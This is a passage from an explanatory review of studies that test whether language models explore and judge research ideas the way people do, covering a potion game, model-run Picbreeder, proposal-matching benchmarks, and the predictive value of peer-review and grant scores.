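People had played on a website with pictures, while the models had read text. To check whether this mattered, the researchers had GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model that can operate a web browser, play a copy of the original game with the same instructions. It chose the same potion as last time in 84% of attempts, had an entropy of 0.30 and scored 18% on the test. It also tended to repeat the ingredients, whether or not they had worked. The text format therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, GPT-5.4 had been told to complete the task at a web address, which may have encouraged it to rush through the game.

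In a second game, players fill fishing nets, and people tend to stick with one kind of catch even after a better one comes along. Gemini and Qwen3 stuck with theirs about as long as people did, and GPT-5 did so for longer. Claude never switched in 30 of 40 runs. This game measures stubbornness more than interest, because the prompt told the models to score as many points as possible. Gemini may also have seen the human results in training, since they were public.

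The potion game is a narrow test of interest. It has only six options, which differ mainly in colour and difficulty, so there is nothing to interest players except mastering them. Students in a psychology study may also guess that the researchers want them to learn all the recipes. Picbreeder users had far more freedom, and no researcher was waiting for them to finish.

### What people did on Picbreeder

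A small network draws each Picbreeder image by turning the coordinates of every point into a brightness and a colour. Visitors choose parents from a set of 15 images, and the software makes the next set by randomly altering the parents' networks, which can grow more complex over time. Visitors can repeat this for as long as they like before publishing a result.

Users of the Picbreeder site had published more than 7,500 images by August 2010, according to *Picbreeder*, a paper by the site's makers. The average image took about 151 generations of breeding, although a single session typically lasted about 20. Few people would have had the patience to get that far if they couldn't continue from each other's work. The images are impressive because the vast majority of images that the networks that draw them can produce are meaningless blobs, as *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*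 (2025) points out.

Picbreeder's best-known image is a car that Kenneth Stanley, one of the site's creators, made by accident. Quanta Magazine (2019) reports that he came across an image resembling an alien face and began breeding from it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, recounts that he suddenly noticed the eyes had moved down the face and now looked like wheels. He bred from that image and soon had a car. The surprise gave him the idea for novelty search, which he later developed with Joel Lehman.

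Stanley would have had no reason to start with an alien if he had been looking for a car. Woolley and Stanley tested this idea in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* by making some of Picbreeder's images, such as a skull and a butterfly, into targets. They used the site's evolutionary algorithm but had a computer select whatever looked most like the target, and it failed to find the images again. This supports the stepping-stone argument, but other methods have done better. For example, gradually adjusting a fixed network's connections works well when the target is known.

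Picbreeder users could also rate images, which recorded their stated interest. Highly rated images had about four times as many highly rated offspring as the average image, but about four times as many people also chose to breed from them. That could account for the whole difference, so the result does not show that ratings identify good stepping stones. Most highly rated images had parents without high ratings, so a system that kept only highly rated images would have lost many of the routes to later highly rated ones.

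The site mostly records what a small group of enthusiasts liked. It had received over 85,000 visits by August 2010, but only about 500 people had registered, and ten of them had published more than half of the top-rated images. A model that failed to breed pictures like theirs might still have a good sense of what most people find interesting.

### Models as picture breeders

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with vision-language models (language models that accept images). The team included Julian Togelius, who had called language models "super normie".

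In each session, a model saw 100 images from the archive and either picked one to breed from or started from scratch. It then chose parents for 20 generations and published one image with a title. Other copies of the model rated the published images. The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each version for 2,000 sessions, repeated it six times, and compared the results with the human archive.

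The researchers first let the models choose when to stop. The models published quickly, often sharing one small variation after another on the same image, so the researchers fixed each session at 20 generations. Half of the human sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer, but the longest lasted 765.

Earle and colleagues used four measures:

- Semantic recall measures how well the archive covers familiar things. For each of 1,824 nouns, a program that compares pictures with words finds the best-matching image, and the score combines these matches.
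- Visual coverage measures how varied the images look. A program places them in a space where similar images lie close together and chooses 100 representatives that are as far apart as possible. It then finds the image that lies furthest from its nearest representative, and that distance is the score.
- Semantic coverage is calculated in the same way from one-sentence captions that Gemini 2.5 Pro writes for the images.
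- Tree balance measures how evenly the archive's family tree branches. It is low if users keep breeding from the same few images.

The score for either kind of coverage is r = maxₓ minᵢ d(x, cᵢ), where x is any image in the archive, cᵢ is one of the 100 representatives and d is the distance between them. An archive with 20 near-copies of each of 100 very different pictures would score near zero, because every image would be close to a representative. To score well, an archive needs more than 100 images that are far apart by this measure.

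| Archive | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 personas | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

The default model was far better than random choice at producing recognisable things, closing most of the gap between the random archive and the human one. But its images were hardly more varied than those from random choice. It found a few forms it could name, such as foxes and fishbones, and published dozens of slight variations on them. Its low tree balance shows that it also kept returning to the same parents. Higher balance isn't necessarily better, though, because random choice had the highest.

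In the human archive, Earle and colleagues traced the ancestry of one car back through a frog and an eye to a face. A similar car made by the models descended from a hood ornament, a dashboard, a car seat and an abstract bird. Most of the models' steps stayed close to cars, while the human steps jumped between subjects. This is only one pair of lineages, but it fits the researchers' general impression that people took bigger leaps between published images.

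The prompt probably contributed to this, because it told the model that its goal was to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects". Picbreeder's users had no such goal, which is why the site interested researchers. A model that keeps refining a fox because it looks like a fox is following its instructions. The experiment therefore compares people who explored freely with models that were given a goal, and the models' good semantic recall may show only that they followed the prompt.

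### Noise that counts as novelty

The human archive also came from many people with different tastes, while the default archive came from one model with one prompt. To imitate a crowd, Earle and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,000 personality traits and gave the model one at random at the start of each session. In one session the model had to act like a weary soldier, and in another it had to search for the yellow of a lemon rind.

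With 1,000 personas, the archive matched the human one in semantic coverage and came close in visual coverage. But 10% to 20% of its images were intricate, mostly grey patterns that looked like noise, and the other versions had almost none of these. In an archive of 2,000 images, that is 200 to 400 patterns, more than the 100 representatives used to calculate coverage. If the program treats the patterns as different from one another, they can keep the score high even when the rest of the archive is repetitive.

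Earle and colleagues suspect that these patterns act somewhat like images designed to fool a neural network. Models with different personas might interpret the same meaningless pattern differently, for example as a swarm of bees or as torn lace. This could make the captions more varied, which would raise semantic coverage. Novelty search has the same weakness, as the robot outside the maze showed. Adding personas also did little to improve semantic recall, which suggests that much of the extra variety was not in recognisable subjects.

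Using fewer personas caused a different problem. With ten, each model tended to stay in its own part of the archive. One that was looking for the red of terracotta published many nearly identical red squares.

Some randomness helped a little. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the model's choices during breeding with random ones, visual coverage rose to 0.638 and semantic coverage to 0.717, with no loss of semantic recall. But the images were often less refined, and replacing all of these choices reduced recall.

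More memory did not reliably help. A model that could see only the current set of images published many duplicates, and one that could also see the previous step did much better. But when the model could see ten steps, its visual coverage fell below that of the model with no memory, and several archives filled with pictures of soda cans seen from above.

A newer model did not help either. Gemini 3 Pro had lower semantic recall than Gemini 2.5 Pro and focused excessively on mushrooms, so greater capability at other work does not automatically make a model a better explorer.

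The measures also miss much of what people valued in the originals. Earle and colleagues found the human images sharper and more evocative, but people and the default model differ by only 0.002 on semantic recall. They did not test this impression by having other people judge the two archives blind, but they suggest doing so as a next step. The human archive comes from a single run of Picbreeder, so nobody knows how much its scores would vary if the site started again with different users.

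### What the prompts asked for

A model's own choices are weak evidence of whether it can predict people's choices. Neither experiment asked a model what would interest a particular learner, as OMNI does. In the potion game, the prompt asked which potion the model would like to create, without mentioning learning or interest. GPT-5 could have known that a student would be bored after making the same potion 20 times and still made it again.

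The student persona came closer to asking for a prediction, and it made little difference to GPT-5. In one version, Earle and colleagues used wording closer to OMNI's, telling the model not to publish images that were "redundant or boring", and let it see its whole session. The resulting archive was about as varied as the default one, and its images were often abstract or noisy. But the prompt was also much longer, so the effect of the wording is unclear.

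OMNI would probably have stopped GPT-5 from making the same potion forever, because OMNI also accounts for learning progress. The potion results are more worrying for developers who let a model set its own goals without such a safeguard.

The existing records would allow a more direct test. Researchers could give a model one student's first 50 choices in the potion game and have it predict the next one. They would need to compare its accuracy with that of simple rules, since predicting that the student will choose the same potion again would be right about 54% of the time. They could also give it Picbreeder's early images and have it predict which ones people went on to breed from. Accurate predictions would suggest that the model had learned something about revealed interest, even if it explored badly on its own.

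### Newer models with time to spare

Most of the models in both experiments date from 2025. Evidence from 2026 is mixed, and none of it repeats either experiment. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer (2026) tested whether agents working on a computing task use a ready-made solution when they come across one. In more than 90% of attempts at one set of tasks, the agents saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task", but they used the command in fewer than 7%. Engländer concludes that they lack the curiosity to investigate unexpected finds. However, some of them may have treated the command as cheating, and all of them already had a task to do.

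In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more freedom. They put 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents had no task and stayed for 30 hours. The island reset every hour, but the agents could keep notes.

They climbed hills, built towers, spelled out words in cubes and used the ring as a basketball hoop, instead of only repeating one success. One threw the rock and found that a hard landing produced new cubes, then repeated the throw to make sure. Another drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, deliberately choosing shapes not yet on its list. This is closer to what people did in the potion game, where they moved on to something new after a success.

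Some of what the agents tried turned out to be useful. Cloos and colleagues later gave them set tasks and compared them with 13 otherwise identical agents that had never seen the island. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two tall towers in an hour, compared with two of the new ones. Six had also discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump. The island's designers had not known this was possible. When the researchers deleted the trick from one agent's notes, that agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the highest peak.

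*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* proposes reserving the word "curiosity" for agents that keep a model of what they are investigating, improve it through experience and use it to decide what to do. The island agents' notes come fairly close to this, but errors in them can hurt performance. One agent wrongly noted that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built poor towers until the researchers deleted the note.

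The choice of model mattered here too. A language model rated the transcripts for signs of play, and those from Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The instructions may also have mattered, because the files for the main experiment described the agent as curious, easily bored and keen to explore.

Cloos and colleagues did not test people on the island, so we can't tell whether the agents chose what people would have chosen. A person given 30 hours, twelve cubes and a ring might also have invented basketball, or might have quit early.

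## Studies comparing model research proposals with what researchers did next

Published papers record what researchers chose to work on, and there are far more of them than potion games or Picbreeder sessions. Supervisors, funders and reviewers limit that choice, but most papers still show that somebody thought a problem was worth months of effort. In 2026, several groups used this record to test language models. In the basic design, researchers take a field's literature up to some date, have models propose what to do next, and compare the proposals with the papers published afterwards.

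A model that does well on such a test can anticipate the interests researchers reveal through their choice of work. A high score is little evidence that the model or the researchers chose well, because a field can spend a year on a fashionable idea that leads nowhere, and a model that predicted this would score highly. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts weak papers as well as strong ones, because a weak paper still shows that somebody chose to pursue its direction. The record of papers omits projects that people started and dropped, and it isn't purely human, since some authors wrote their 2026 papers with the help of language models.

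### How to score a match

Zhong and colleagues had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals, then compared them with 11,566 papers from January to August 2026. The models could search the literature up to the end of 2025. The study covered four areas of computer science: machine learning systems (making models run efficiently), code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research.

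Citation matching measures whether proposals build on the same earlier work as the papers. For each proposal and paper, the researchers divide the number of sources that both cite by the number of different sources that they cite between them. Suppose a paper cites works A, B, C and D, and a proposal cites C, D, E and F. They share two of six sources, so the score is 0.33. Each proposal then gets the score of its closest paper, and each paper gets the score of its closest proposal. If a is the average over proposals and h is the average over papers, the final score is

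citation matching = 2ah / (a + h)

A model that wrote the same good proposal 300 times could have a high value of a, but h would be low because most papers would have no proposal close to them.

Idea matching first summarizes each abstract under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each 2026 paper, the system finds the five most similar proposals, and a language model judges, for each heading, whether any of them agrees with the paper. The weight of a heading is −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that agree with another human paper under it, so rarer kinds of agreement count for more. For papers on machine learning systems, p is 28% for problems and 4% for approaches, so the weights are about 1.8 and 4.6.

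One of the 2026 papers is about language models made of many parts, called experts, of which only a few run at a time. Fetching experts from slow memory causes delays. The paper's method retrains the component that picks the experts so that it favours recently used ones. One proposal had the same problem and motivation, but it left the language model unchanged and tried to predict which experts would be needed, so as to fetch them early. It received a little over a quarter of the available scoring weight. A second proposal, written by the same model as the first, also retrained the component, and it matched the paper's approach and research plan as well as its problem and motivation.

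### What the models proposed

Zhong and colleagues also scored the 2026 papers against one another, which gives a human baseline. On average, the models reached about 26% of this baseline on citation matching and 18% on idea matching. No model reached half of it in any area, whatever information it had about the field.

On average, the 2026 papers match only about 12% of one another's weighted idea content. Researchers in the same field and year mostly have different ideas, so it is normal for a good proposal not to match any particular paper. But the models' proposals match the papers much less, at about 2%.

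The comparison favours people in some ways. A larger pool makes a close match more likely, and the human pool held between 1,136 and 5,188 papers, while the models usually had 300 proposals per batch. Authors could also read new work that came out during 2026, and some probably published several related papers. But pool size doesn't explain much of the gap. When two of the models wrote as many proposals as there were papers, up to 17 times more than before, matching rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

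The table shows the percentage of papers in machine learning systems that had a match under each heading. The researchers assigned each model a topic.

| Source of the match | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3 | 42.6 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0 | 20.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |

Both the models and people matched problems far more often than approaches, because an approach is more specific. But the models were further behind people on approaches than on problems. Llama 4 Scout matched problems about 35% as often as other papers did and approaches about 22% as often. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were about 6% and 2.5%.

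DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals on automated research show a similar pattern. When the model was given proposals from an earlier round, its own proposals covered more than 90% of the tasks and more than 90% of the methods in the human papers, weighted by how often people used them. But they covered only about half of the combinations of task and method. The model also proposed building benchmarks, or standard tests, about two to four times as often as people did, depending on what information it had about the field.

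The researchers tried giving models more information about the field by assigning topics, listing the most popular tasks and methods, and showing them one another's proposals. These changes greatly affected how varied the models' reading was but had little effect on how closely their proposals matched the papers. Models given the list of popular tasks and methods had the lowest citation matching in 19 of 24 comparisons.

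Training on the papers doesn't seem to have helped the models either. Four of the six came out in 2026 and may have had some of the papers in their training data, but the two older models matched more ideas. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest, matched the most, yet expert reviewers rated its proposals lowest, which is a good reason not to treat matching as a measure of quality. Most of the six are their makers' smaller, cheaper models, so the strongest models might do better.

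### The proposals that no paper shared

A proposal that matches no paper could be a bad idea or a good one that researchers have neglected. To find out which was more common, Zhong and colleagues had 11 experienced reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 papers without being told which were which. Half of the proposals matched a 2026 paper in at least the problem they addressed. The table gives average ratings out of 100.

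| Documents | Overall | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that a proposal matched | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Papers that no proposal matched | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| Proposals that matched a paper | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Proposals that matched no paper | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. The ratings give this only limited support. Matched and unmatched proposals have almost the same overall rating. Their expected success differs by 7.6 points, about a third of one step on the reviewers' five-step scale, and each group had only 48 proposals.

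The gap between proposals and papers is larger, but this may be partly because the reviewers read abstracts. The abstract of a finished paper usually reports that the method worked, which a proposal can't do. The reviewers also judged 86% of the proposals to be AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so any prejudice against machine-written ideas could have lowered the proposals' ratings.

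An average can also hide a few good ideas, and a researcher looking for neglected directions may need only a few. One reviewer mistook an unmatched proposal by Claude Haiku 4.5 for a human paper and scored it 75 overall but only 40 for expected success.

### When a vague forecast counts as a hit

Match rates depend heavily on what counts as a match. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models forecast research on 52 machine learning topics from 12 monthly starting points. For each topic and month, a model read some of the earlier literature and listed five ideas. A list counted as a success if at least one idea matched a paper from roughly the next four months.

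Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small and old model, had the best result, at 95%. GPT-4.1 reached 76% with the same method. But the Qwen model's forecasts were also less specific, and broad forecasts are easier to match. For example, a forecast that somebody will make language models more reliable is almost certain to come true. When another language model rated forecasts for breadth without seeing the later papers, the broadest group matched a paper about 41% of the time and the narrowest about 21%.

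Breadth may not explain the whole difference, and Li and colleagues say they can't estimate its share. People also find such matches hard to judge. In an earlier exercise, human annotators' agreement score was only 0.135, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Comparing the 95% with the IdeaTaste figures therefore doesn't show that one group's models had better taste. Vague wording might also explain why Llama 4 Scout's low-rated proposals matched so many papers, although Zhong and colleagues did not measure this.

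Selection can also raise the match rate. In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) took 643 papers in machine learning, medicine and four natural sciences, gave seven models the earlier works that each paper cites, and had each model make five guesses at the paper's idea. Between 3.4% and 15.0% of the guesses matched, depending on the model and field. The four best models then reviewed one another's guesses, revised their own, and used a tournament to pick five of the 20 for each paper. The average match rate rose to 36.0%.

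This need not conflict with the small benefit that Zhong and colleagues found from writing more proposals, because the scores measure different things. IdeaTaste counts a paper as matched if any retrieved proposal matches it, so discarding bad proposals can't raise the score. Here the score is the share of final guesses that match, and discarding bad guesses raises it a great deal. The improvement suggests that models may be better at recognising ideas researchers would pursue than at producing them, which is encouraging for a system that uses a model as a filter.

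But it is unclear how much of the improvement came from recognition, because the models also revised their guesses. The researchers had chosen the four models by their scores on the same papers, and also used them to judge the final matches, though no model judged its own. A reference list is also a strong hint, because a paper's authors compile it with their idea already in mind.

### Choosing between two directions

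*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) avoids much of the matching problem by having models choose between research directions. Trehan and Chopra extracted the goal, main results and suggestions for future work from each of 19 machine learning papers. They then paired these suggestions with suggestions from similar papers, which gave 80 pairs.

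One project trained agents to answer questions by searching biomedical papers. The researchers suggested giving the agents tools that scientists use, such as one for following citations. The alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions. Either would be a sensible next step.

Eight models chose from each pair twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time. A model that picked at random would choose the authors' direction both times in 25% of pairs, choose the alternative both times in 25%, and change its answer in 50%.

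| Model | Authors' direction both times | Alternative both times | Changed with the order | Authors' direction, average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 23.8% | 13.8% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 21.2% | 28.7% | 64% |
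| Qwen3 Max | 50.0% | 23.8% | 26.2% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 55% |

All eight models beat 25%, the score expected from random guessing, but so would a model with firm but arbitrary preferences. It would never change its answer, so it would agree with the authors both times in about half of the pairs. The last column is more informative because it adds half of the changed answers to the first column, since a model that changes its answer agrees with the authors in one of its two answers. Chance on this measure is 50% for both random guessing and arbitrary preferences, and the two weakest models are not far above it.

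Ten people also tried 23 of the pairs, and 61.1% of their choices matched the authors'. This figure can't be compared directly with the models' 45.0% to 67.5%, because each person saw a pair in only one order and would agree half the time by guessing. The last column allows a closer comparison and would put people below six of the eight models, but the people answered only some of the pairs and could skip any they found unclear. Six of the ten had three years of machine learning experience or less, so experts might choose differently.

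A program that always picked the direction closer in meaning to the project description would have scored 80%, higher than every model, because the authors' direction was the closer one in 64 of the 80 pairs. Agreement may therefore partly reflect an ability to match suggestions to projects rather than a sense of what is worth doing.

The models often disagreed with the authors on the same pairs. In 24 of the pairs, at least four of the eight models chose the alternative both times. Trehan and Chopra reran these steady disagreements with a prompt that asked the models to predict what the authors would choose, rather than say what the project should do next. The models kept to the alternative in 73% of cases and switched to the authors' direction in only 7%. So in most of the disagreements, the model mispredicted the authors' choice rather than knowingly departing from it. The rerun covered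 only pairs where a model had already disagreed with the authors, so it can't show how well models predict authors' choices overall.

Future-work suggestions are also closer to stated interest than to revealed interest, because authors can call a direction important and then work on something else. Trehan and Chopra did not check what those authors did next. The alternatives may also have been better ideas.

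### Always building bridges

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) tested whether models propose the same kinds of research as people, which a model could do even if it matched few individual papers. They used 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, and had nine models propose a new idea from the same works. A language model then sorted every idea by motivation and method, with seven categories for each.

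The need to connect separate lines of work motivated 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the ideas from each model. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. People more often changed one specific thing. In one-sentence summaries of the ideas, "replace" was the main verb for about 9% of the human ideas and 1% of those from two of the models. "Integrate" was the main verb for about 2% of the human ideas and 34% of those from the same two models.

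Chen and colleagues measure the overall gap as

distance = ½ Σ |human share − model share|

with the sum taken over the categories. This is the fraction of a model's ideas that would have to change category to reproduce the human mix. For motivations, it ranged from 0.35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.52 for GPT-OSS-120B.

The task itself encourages bridging, because the prompt told the models to look for gaps across a handful of papers, and an obvious response is to connect them. The human authors received no such list or instruction. However, the models showed the same preference under other prompts, and two changes that might have brought them closer to the human mix of ideas moved them further from it. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, the share of its ideas that called for connections rose from 49.7% to 71.1%. Giving models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts also widened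 the gap.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals scored slightly better than the human ones for being specific and avoiding stock phrases, but they still fell into a different mix of categories, so poor quality alone doesn't explain their narrow range. For an open-ended system, that narrow range may matter more than the quality of any single proposal, because the system gets each new idea from the same model.

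### Training models on what researchers did next

If the published record contains the missing taste, developers can try to train it into a model. For *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built training examples from 2,823 papers at three large machine learning conferences in 2024. Each example contained a research question, up to five earlier papers, and a proposal that a language model had reconstructed from the published paper. Most versions also included reasoning that might have led to the proposal.

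They tested the trained models on papers from 2025. For each proposal, a program finds the ten most similar papers, a language model rates how closely the proposal agrees with each, and the highest rating becomes the proposal's score. Training raised the average score for Qwen2.5-14B from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100, a relative gain of 10.6%. Two smaller models gained about 5%.

The models improved after further training on a few thousand examples, which suggests that pretraining had not given them a fully usable sense of where research was heading. The gains are modest, though, and some of them may come from learning what a well-organised proposal looks like. The models also didn't have to decide what to work on, because the test supplied a research question taken from a 2025 paper. Before the further training, Qwen2.5-14B scored 62.6 with the question alone and 63.0 with the earlier papers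 as well, so the researchers' choice of question accounted for most of its score.

Experts liked the trained model's proposals more than the score alone would guarantee. In 60 comparisons with proposals drawn from published papers, the trained model's proposals won 25, lost 25 and tied 10. Against the untrained model's proposals, they won more often than they lost. The three judges seldom agreed unanimously in the comparisons with paper-derived proposals, so the even result may partly reflect how hard the proposals are to tell apart.

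Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score rewards mainstream and incremental work, and can penalise an original proposal that nobody has pursued yet. Only the closest paper counts, so the safest way to score well is to propose work in a crowded area, where a similar paper is bound to appear. A model trained heavily on this score might become very good at proposing what the field will do next, but never propose anything else.

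### Whether disagreement is a fault

A model that only predicted next year's papers would be of limited use, because people were about to write them anyway. A model would be more valuable if it shared researchers' sense of a good idea and applied it where they had not looked. Its proposals would match few later papers, but so would those of a model without that sense, so a low match rate would not distinguish the two.

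Research communities probably neglect some ideas, because researchers follow fashions, work with the equipment they have, and need funding. Stanley, for example, said he could not offer funders his most interesting ideas. An idea without a match is also not necessarily bad. In the blind review, the human papers that no proposal matched were rated about the same as the others.

The models' proposals also included new ideas. Zhong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals on automated research shared 4% to 6% of their weighted content with the literature up to 2025. The 2026 papers shared about 10%, partly because research groups often continue their own work.

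But the models' disagreements with people don't look much like independent exploration. Models from different companies rejected the same suggestions by authors and kept proposing to connect things. *PreScience* (2026) reports that a simulated year of model-generated papers was less diverse and less novel than the papers people wrote in the same period. Budd and Scarfe's case for letting people follow their own interests depends on those interests being different, and a thousand proposals that depart from the human record in the same direction explore much less than a thousand varied ones would.

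A filter that removes near-copies of old tasks can work without predicting what researchers will do next. The evidence is more worrying for a system that chooses its own research programme, because the models were weakest at turning a recognised problem into a specific plan that experts expected to work.

Agreement with the community may also become a worse standard over time. If more researchers take ideas from language models, published papers will come to resemble the models' proposals, and match rates will rise even if the models' judgment has not improved.

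Some of the unmatched proposals may match papers published later. Zhong and colleagues compared the proposals with only eight months of papers, but designed the benchmark to be repeated every year. They could keep the proposals written from the 2025 literature and check them again against papers from 2027 and 2028. They could also mix unmatched proposals with unpublished human ideas, show them to researchers without identifying who wrote each one, and record which ones the researchers chose to work on.

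## How well people's own judgments predict later value

A language model could copy human taste perfectly and still choose badly if people are bad at predicting what will prove valuable. Science provides good records for checking this, because reviewers score papers and grant proposals before anyone knows what will come of them, and researchers can later compare the scores with the outcomes. Reviewers judge rigour and feasibility as well as interest, so a low score does not always mean that the reviewer found the work uninteresting.

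### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014, the machine learning conference NeurIPS reviewed about 10% of its 1,678 submissions twice. The chairs picked these papers at random and sent each one to two independent committees, each of which assigned it at least three reviewers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process.

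| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%, and each accepted only about half of the other's choices. If they had accepted papers at random, that share would have been about 24%. The estimate of one half is rough because so few papers were accepted, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 38% to 64%. But *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that when the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment, they also found that a second round of reviewing would have changed about half of the accepted list. *The Review Lottery* (2026) puts the 2021 disagreement at 23.0%.

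Cortes and Lawrence also modelled each 2014 score as the sum of three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of this paper

With leniency removed, the other two parts of the scores had almost equal variances, 1.28 and 1.27. So about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

Seven years later, they looked up how often other papers had cited the submissions. They used the logarithm of the citation count, so that a few famous papers would not dominate the result.

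| Papers | What reviewers rated | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Quality | 0.05 |
| Accepted | Potential for major impact | 0.16 |
| Accepted | Confidence in their own review | 0.25 |
| Rejected | Quality | 0.22 |

Among the accepted papers, quality scores barely predicted later citations. Reviewers did a little better when asked directly about impact. Their confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, perhaps because reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which also attract more citations.

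Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The first claim overstates the reviewers' ability, since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in citations. Cortes and Lawrence could also find only 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, one of which had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

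### How selection hides skill

A near-zero correlation among accepted papers can make reviewers look worse than they are. Suppose a panel scores eight proposals and funds the four with the highest scores. The last row gives the value each proposal would produce if funded, which nobody will observe for the unfunded proposals, A to D.

| Proposal | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
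| Panel's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Value if funded | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Across all eight proposals, the correlation between score and value is 0.76, and the panel funded the four best. Among those four, the correlation is zero, so someone who studied only the funded projects would conclude that the panel chose no better than chance.

The effect of selection is usually smaller than this. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its submissions. If scores and outcomes both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.20 across all submissions would shrink to about 0.10 among the accepted quarter. Selection could therefore have halved the correlation at NeurIPS, but it is unlikely to have hidden a strong one.

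Some rejected papers are later published elsewhere, so their citations can be compared with those of accepted papers. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* (Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2011) compared 128 papers that the journal published with 243 that it rejected and other journals published. The papers it published had a citation rate about 45% higher. The journal's editors may have chosen better papers, or publication in the journal may have brought those papers more readers.

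Bornmann and Daniel (2010), in *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication*, found that 78% of the papers a leading chemistry journal accepted were correct choices. They stress that such a figure means little unless we know what share of submissions were suitable. If 75% were suitable, picking at random would do almost as well, but if only 20% were, 78% would be impressive.

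### Grant scores do predict later output

The most favourable evidence about reviewers comes from 137,215 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health funded from 1980 to 2008. Each application had a percentile score from a committee of scientists. Grants with better scores led to more publications, citations and patents.

The link between scores and later output held when the analysis compared grants that the same committee had scored in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications and grants, career stage and institution. It therefore wasn't just because well-known applicants get good scores and also produce well-known work. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, went with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. It also went with 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited of their year, so reviewers seem to have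 had some ability to spot exceptional work. All these projects had funding, so the results can't simply reflect the advantage of having money.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better but found that the scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. *Research Funding*, an article in favour of awarding grants partly by lottery, cites two earlier and smaller NIH studies that also found poor prediction.

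The two analyses are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. The average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is therefore about 43 citations, which is real but small compared with the spread among individual grants. Fang and colleagues also looked only at the best-scored grants, which makes the selection problem worse.

A weak signal is more useful when it guides many choices. A 15% improvement is valuable to an agency that funds thousands of projects, but it helps a scientist little in choosing between two. An open-ended system that can try thousands of tasks that each take little compute is more like the agency.

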